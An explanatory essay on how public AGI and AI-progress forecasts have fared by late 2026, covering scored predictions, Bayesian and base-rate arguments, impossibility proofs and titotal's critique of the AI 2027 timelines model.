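In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss for code worldwide. The prediction was closer to true inside AI companies, and by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software finished, because people still had to review the code.

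Anthropic has also predicted AGI-like systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50% while others are less definite. Nobody can give the prediction a Brier score unless Anthropic states a specific probability.

### Selection

AI Forecast Ledger has settled five predictions, and only one came true. By contrast, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people, including AI experts and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics, had expected slower progress. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they said six months, they should have been read as meaning six to eighteen.

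The ledger and Todd disagree partly because they chose different predictions. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and moderate forecasts seldom get attention. Todd mostly used benchmarks and revenue, which have clear numbers but don't measure whether AI can do a whole job. Even on benchmarks, the direction of the error varies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters overestimated that year's progress, though not by enough to justify a large change of view.

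The largest error on Todd's list is about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026, and an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Todd reports that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's own tallies omit this remark because it was not on any of his yearly lists.

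### Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. The 2027 date in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was the team's modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, as they explained in a note added to the scenario in November 2025. Their medians were later, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. News reports often leave out this distinction and say that Kokotajlo predicted AGI in 2027 and then postponed it.

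The team was not always clear about this. Eli Lifland, one of its members, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to depict what seemed most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and lists the medians themselves:

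| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest figures are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2020 statement was about a "point of no return" rather than AGI. The April 2026 row is calculated from the shift of about 18 months given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than matching ordinary people.

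The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's date had moved later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but it then moved earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, depending on the team member.

None of these medians can be checked yet, but the AI 2027 scenario also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used 2026 data and put the range at 70–90% as of August. They thought the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 and about China's best models being roughly six months behind. It wrongly predicted that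 China would have merged its AI projects by now, and it overestimated public attention to AI.

The team's August model then missed in the other direction. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If that is correct, the forecast earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the team changed its dates substantially based on one partly redacted report.

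### The results together

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Dispute over wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: text-trained models will never learn that an object moves with its table | January 2022 | None | Wrong | Whether a right answer shows understanding |
| Marcus to Musk: AI will not do three of five tasks | June 2022 | 2029 | Open, leaning against Marcus | "Single system" added in 2024 |
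| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong | Little |
| LeCun: human-level AI about a decade away | 2024 | About 2034 | Open | His statements differ by years |
| AI researchers: famous open problem solved around 2054 | December 2024 | None (median date) | Solved in 2026 | Little |
| Brundage: AI can do eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open, leaning towards Marcus | "Calibre", "reliably", "almost any" |
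| Marcus: 17 high-confidence predictions | New Year 2025 | End of 2025 | 16 right by his count | Several have no test |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong | "May" |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong | Whose code |
| Anthropic: AGI-like systems | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open | How probable |
| Kokotajlo: median of 2028 for AGI | April 2025 | None (median date) | Open | Press reports used the mode, 2027 |
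| Chollet: a leading model saturates ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | March 2026 | About March 2027 | Happened in September with an adapter | Whether the adapter counts |
| AI Futures Project: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up | August 2026 | November 2026 | Happened, on METR's estimate | How reliable the estimate is |

### Present failures, future limits and arrival dates

Skeptics have been most reliable about the failures of current systems. Marcus was right that models would still invent facts and that most agents would disappoint in 2025. But such claims go out of date quickly, and failures in one year have been a poor guide to what models will fail at the next.

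Claims about future limits have the worst record in the table. LeCun's "never" was proved wrong after about a year, and the researchers' median forecast for mathematics was almost three decades too late. Both predictions concern things that are easy to state and test, so they are weaker evidence about limits on physical skill or open-ended work, which are still unsettled.

Company leaders' shortest forecasts for AGI's arrival failed, and everyone who said "not this year" has been right so far. Those correct predictions are weak evidence about whose timeline is better. Someone with a median of 2028 might have given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, and someone who thought it decades away might have given 1%. When it didn't arrive, their Brier scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.0001, a negligible difference.

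Their scores will differ much more at the end of 2027. Marcus has predicted no AGI by then. If he means this with 95% confidence, and a member of the AI Futures Project gives AGI a 65% chance, their Brier scores will be 0.0025 for Marcus and 0.42 for the member if AGI doesn't arrive, or 0.90 for Marcus and 0.12 for the member if it does. The comparison may not be valid if someone deliberately slows AI development, because the project's forecasts assume that nobody will.

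## Can a critique that ignores the technical literature rebut a forecast?

Some of the best-known critics of AGI forecasts give no date or probability that could be scored. They argue that the forecasters have money at stake, that AI researchers have been wrong before, that "AGI" has no definite meaning, or that no machine could think as people do. These arguments rarely mention scaling laws or time horizons. Whether this omission matters depends on how the argument is meant to count against a forecast.

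### Rebutting and undercutting

A defeater is something a person learns that removes or weakens a reason for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the person who painted it says it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the wall isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. Red and white walls look alike under that lamp, so the wall's appearance is no longer evidence of its colour, but the lamp is no evidence that the wall is white. Defeat can also be partial, as McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat*. A faint red lamp, for example, would weaken your reason to think the wall is red without removing it.

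Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032. A critic who wants to rebut it needs a reason to think the true chance is different, while one who wants to undercut it needs only a reason to distrust the evidence behind it. Successful undercutting shows that the forecaster wasn't justified in saying 50%, but 50% might still be about right.

### Motive and ideology

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist, argues that technology billionaires and the thinkers around them share an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence and space settlement will solve every human problem. He says this belief is profitable, promises an escape from death, and excuses believers from dealing with ordinary politics. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label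 for a mix of technologies. In their view, predictions of superintelligence, even frightening ones, help companies sell products and distract the public from harms such as surveillance and worse jobs. Much of both books is about power and present harms, and those arguments don't depend on when AGI arrives.

As a reason to doubt a date, an expert's motive works through Bayes' rule. When someone predicts AGI by 2032, a listener should update as follows:

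$$\frac{P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{prediction})}{P(\text{no AGI} \mid \text{prediction})} = \frac{P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{no AGI})} \times \frac{P(\text{prediction} \mid \text{AGI})}{P(\text{prediction} \mid \text{no AGI})}$$

A reader might start by giving AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The head of an AI company then predicts AGI by that date. The reader thinks the executive would make this prediction 80% of the time if AGI were coming by then and 20% of the time if it weren't. The ratio of these likelihoods is 4, so the odds become even and the probability rises to 50%. The reader then learns how much the value of the executive's shares depends on the prediction, and decides that the executive would have made it in either case. The ratio becomes 1 and the probability returns to 20%.

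| Reader's starting probability | Trusts the expert (ratio 4) | Trusts the expert a little (ratio 1.5) | Ignores the expert (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

Discounting the expert never lowers a reader's probability of AGI below where it started, because that would require executives to predict AGI more often when it isn't coming than when it is. That starting probability need not be low, since it includes everything else the reader knows, such as METR's measurements.

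Shared ideology is a more damaging charge than private motive because it reduces the number of independent forecasts. Suppose five forecasters each predict AGI, and each prediction alone would double the odds. If they reached their views independently, a reader who started at 5% should move to 63%. If four of them took their view from the fifth, the reader should move only to 10%. Many short timelines come from people who read the same blogs and cite each other's models, so Becker has a point against simply counting forecasts.

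But some evidence doesn't fit a purely financial explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was ready to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. Statements against a speaker's interest are also more informative when the speaker's motives are suspect, and Google DeepMind made one in October when it reported that it had found no significant speed-up from AI.

### Failed predictions and what they are evidence of

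In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critics cite failed predictions like this one as a reason to dismiss current forecasts. These failures could undercut AI experts' testimony by showing that the experts are unreliable, or rebut it by showing that AGI is unlikely soon.

The best-known study of expert reliability is *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years from when the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, that forecast is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

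The finding about experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column dividing experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. They counted the 62 predictions with that entry as expert and the other 33 as non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several AI researchers appeared in both groups. Sotala confirmed the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

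Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the groups look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The correction is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls a defeater-defeater. It removes one reason to distrust experts but doesn't show that they are accurate. People who work on AGI gave the earliest dates, which could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm.

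Collections of public predictions also favour bold ones. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most appear to have expected human-level AI only after 2014. They were right, but people discussing AI's failed promises don't quote them. We should also expect a run of failed forecasts whether AGI is near or far. On the morning of the Wright brothers' first flight, every forecast of powered flight whose deadline had passed had been wrong.

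### Where base rates count directly

A base rate rebuts a forecast when it gives a probability for the event itself. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which is 70 years without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If nothing else is known, then after $n$ failures the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ attempts is

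$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If each year counts as one attempt, AGI has a 5/76 (about 7%) chance of arriving in the next five years and a 12% chance in the next ten. This calculation doesn't use any information about anyone's motives or reliability. A forecaster who gives 50% for the next five years needs evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 14.

The weak point is the use of years as the unit, which counts a year when a few dozen researchers shared one slow computer as much as 2026. Suppose an attempt is instead a fixed amount of computing or research spending, and the next five years will bring as much of it as the whole period since 1956. Then $m$ is about equal to $n$, and the rule gives nearly 50%. A critic who has never read a machine-learning paper can do the calculation in years. To defend that choice of unit over computing or spending, the critic has to argue about what drives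 progress in AI, which is the subject of the technical literature.

### Vagueness

Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that fears about superintelligence rest on intuitions about a word that nobody has defined. If he is right, it is unclear what would make a forecast of AGI true, and asking whether it is accurate makes little sense.

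The objection that "AGI" is too vague concerns the content of the forecast, so Pollock's two kinds of defeater don't cover it. It also applies to skeptics, because if "AGI by 2030" is too vague to be true, so is "no AGI by 2030". A vague word can still have clear cases, as "bald" does, and an AI that could do every job would be AGI under any of the usual definitions. Forecasters can avoid most of the problem by giving a separate date for each definition, or by forecasting something measurable, as Ajeya Cotra did with METR's time horizon.

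Adams prefers to ask how hard problems are, using computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Some critics have used that theory to argue that AGI is impossible.

### Dreyfus and impossibility in principle

A critique that ignores the technical literature can still rebut a forecast, but its premises must apply to the systems in question. A proof that AGI cannot exist would rebut every forecast of it without addressing METR's charts, just as an engineer can reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying the plans.

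Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing AI in the 1960s, attacked the assumption that thinking consists of following rules. He argued that people can cross a room or hold a conversation without consulting a list of facts, because their bodies, needs and years of practice let them notice what is relevant. A program that needs a rule to decide which facts are relevant also needs a rule for when to apply that rule, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that programs made of explicit rules would do well on small artificial problems and fail in everyday situations.

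Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based AI of his time, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism among its five cases. But LLMs don't answer questions by following hand-written rules. Training adjusts a network until relevant details influence the output, which avoids the endless regress of rules. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought neural networks had a better chance than rule-based programs, though they doubted that a network would generalize as people do without a human-like body and needs. That doubt resembles LeCun's, and only tests of actual systems can settle it.

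### The proof by van Rooij and colleagues

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), where they say they have proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing required grows too fast for any realistic machine. In their view, any AI system built in the near future can be no more than a "decoy".

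In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions and can sample as many examples as needed of what people did in various situations. The task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves like a person in new situations at least slightly more often than chance. A method that could always find such a program quickly would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a computer receives strings of 0s and 1s with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Complexity theorists have shown that this problem is intractable under assumptions that most of them accept, so if those assumptions hold, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

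In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap between the claim and the proof. The argument works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including data designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; a person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance.

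Guerzhoy shows the consequence by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs". The same steps would then prove that no computer can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection that networks learned to classify well in 2012. They would also prove that no computer can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some data are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

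One way to repair the proof might be to base it on human behaviour that really is unpredictable, such as writing messages encrypted with a secret random key. No machine can learn to predict the encrypted text, but another person couldn't either, so failing to predict it wouldn't make a machine less than human. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and rule out every design whose built-in tendencies happen to suit human data, as some networks' tendencies suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible. Members of the group still hold their view, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article from June 2026, repeats that existing systems cannot realistically have people's general abilities.

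Another difficulty with using complexity theory in this way is that intractability describes how the computation needed grows as problems get larger, not how much any one case needs. Working out who wins at chess on a board of any size takes time that grows exponentially with the board, yet programs easily beat world champions on the ordinary board without solving the game. Gwern makes a similar reply to arguments from complexity, adding that they leave out extra computing resources and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) considers a related argument about mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, but the theorems people care about may be much easier than the worst cases, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that at least some are.

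### Five kinds of limit

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the claimed limit. The table gives an example of each type.

| Claimed limit on language models | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can do what people do | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about unprovable truths |
| A computer could do it, but only in an impossibly long time | Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can efficiently compute everything an action leaves unchanged |
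| A network could do it, but cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues; LeCun on world models |
| The network cannot represent the necessary procedure | Bender and colleagues' description of LLMs as "stochastic parrots" |
| Human language isn't computation at all | Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that text alone cannot lead to meaning |

The "parrots" argument compares LLMs to older programs that predicted the next word by counting which words had followed the last few. Such a program cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, because it uses only the last few words. Whether an LLM has the same weakness depends on its design and training, so Bender's argument is partly technical, even though *The AI Con* is mostly about other things.

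Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are claims about what a network can learn from a feasible amount of data. LeCun, for instance, denies that a large network would acquire a good world model from text, not that it could contain one. No one has proved such a limit for human-level language, so a critic who asserts one has to look at what networks have learned.

### titotal and the AI 2027 model

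In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025), a computational physicist, describes himself as "certainly no expert" in AI. He read the roughly 300 lines of code behind the dates in the scenario *AI 2027*, rewrote the procedure as equations and checked them against METR's data.

The model forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough. One forecaster set the required horizon at about six weeks of work and another at ten years. The forecasters put somewhat less than half their probability on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

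That small percentage has a large effect. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one takes a fraction $\alpha$ less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + T_0(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}$$

If the first doubling takes six months and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the next ones take 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on, and infinitely many finish within 60 months.

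| Doublings completed | Months passed | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 39.1 | 256 hours, or six working weeks |
| 20 | 52.7 | 131 working years |
| 40 | 59.1 | 137 million working years |

The model's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. In the six-month example, an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would need nearly 59 of the 60 months to reach 15 minutes, then about six weeks to reach infinity. The model also assigned no uncertainty to $\alpha$, although $\alpha$ largely determines the answer. With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite after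 120 months if $\alpha$ is 5% and after 30 months if it is 20%.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He endorsed none of them and offered no forecast of his own.

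### The authors' reply

The forecasters replied in detail in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They say it makes no sense to lower the starting horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should take much longer to complete its next doubling. In the six-month example, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 22 years for its first doubling, for the doubling time to fall to six months by the time it reached 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't explain why $\alpha$ should be 10%.

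They rely mainly on two arguments for that. The first, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. The second is that very long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows when the acceleration begins. Eli Lifland's own intuitions implied that each doubling should take 7% less time at short horizons and 30% less at long ones.

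titotal did find a bug. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between them, the code took the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1, which gives 1.87. Extended into the past, the faulty version implied that AI had once slowed research down, which is how titotal noticed that something was wrong.

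Fixing that bug alone delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median for this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. It also admitted that a graph it had publicised did not come from the model, and added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

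Progress has been about as fast as the *AI 2027* model assumed, but the events of 2026 don't settle the dispute because, as titotal argued, the data can't identify the right curve. If METR's latest 50% horizon of about 40 hours corresponds to ten hours at 80% success, it is close to the accelerating curve, which reaches about 12 hours after 20 months without counting any speedup of research by AI. Over the same 20 months, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would give a horizon of about five hours, and METR's original seven months would give about two, but a constant 3.8 months would also give ten.

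In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, a less technical critique of the same scenario, Marcus complains that the scenario makes one nightmare vivid without seriously analyzing the alternatives. That is a fair description of the story, and Lifland told AXRP that the team had forced itself to choose specific details it knew were unlikely, such as an AI's goals. A reader who accepts Marcus's criticism will trust the story less, but won't know how much to change the date. titotal's critique also mainly weakened the support for the forecast, but he worked through the equations, so he could express the effect on the forecast as a number that others could check. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critique on those grounds in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

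### Interested sources and the place of judgment

The technical literature deserves suspicion because much of it comes from companies that profit from optimism. Readers should be more suspicious of results that require more trust in the source. Anyone can check Anthropic's proof about permanents by running Lean, so the company's motives hardly matter there. They matter more for OpenAI's loss figures, which come from private code, and for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

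Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a model that is no better than the last one, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one test will show an improvement, which the company can truthfully announce. Someone outside the field can raise this problem, but finding out whether it affected a particular result means reading the study. Critics have interests too. They sell books, and LeCun's company is developing an alternative to LLMs.

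The other objection is that forecasts rest on judgment, so technical knowledge deserves no special authority. titotal found an example in the more complicated version of the *AI 2027* model. That version was supposed to begin by extrapolating scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code never used the extrapolation. The forecasters entered their own dates instead. They replied that the extrapolation had informed those dates, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

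titotal would rather people made plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project accepts that advice but argues that it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school will act differently if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that time than if it has a 60% chance, and refusing to give a number usually means acting as though the chance were close to zero. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, likewise accepts his technical points and defends using imperfect models.

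If judgment is unavoidable, outsiders are entitled to use theirs. A historian may know more than a programmer about how often confident predictions of new technology come true, and a hospital manager may know more about how slowly institutions change, although that matters more for AI's effects than for when AGI arrives. But to dispute the forecast, they have to turn what they know into a probability. They could start with Laplace's rule, which gives 7% for the next five years. Anyone who prefers that figure to the forecasters' models can defend treating each year as a trial, say what evidence would change the figure, and let others score it.
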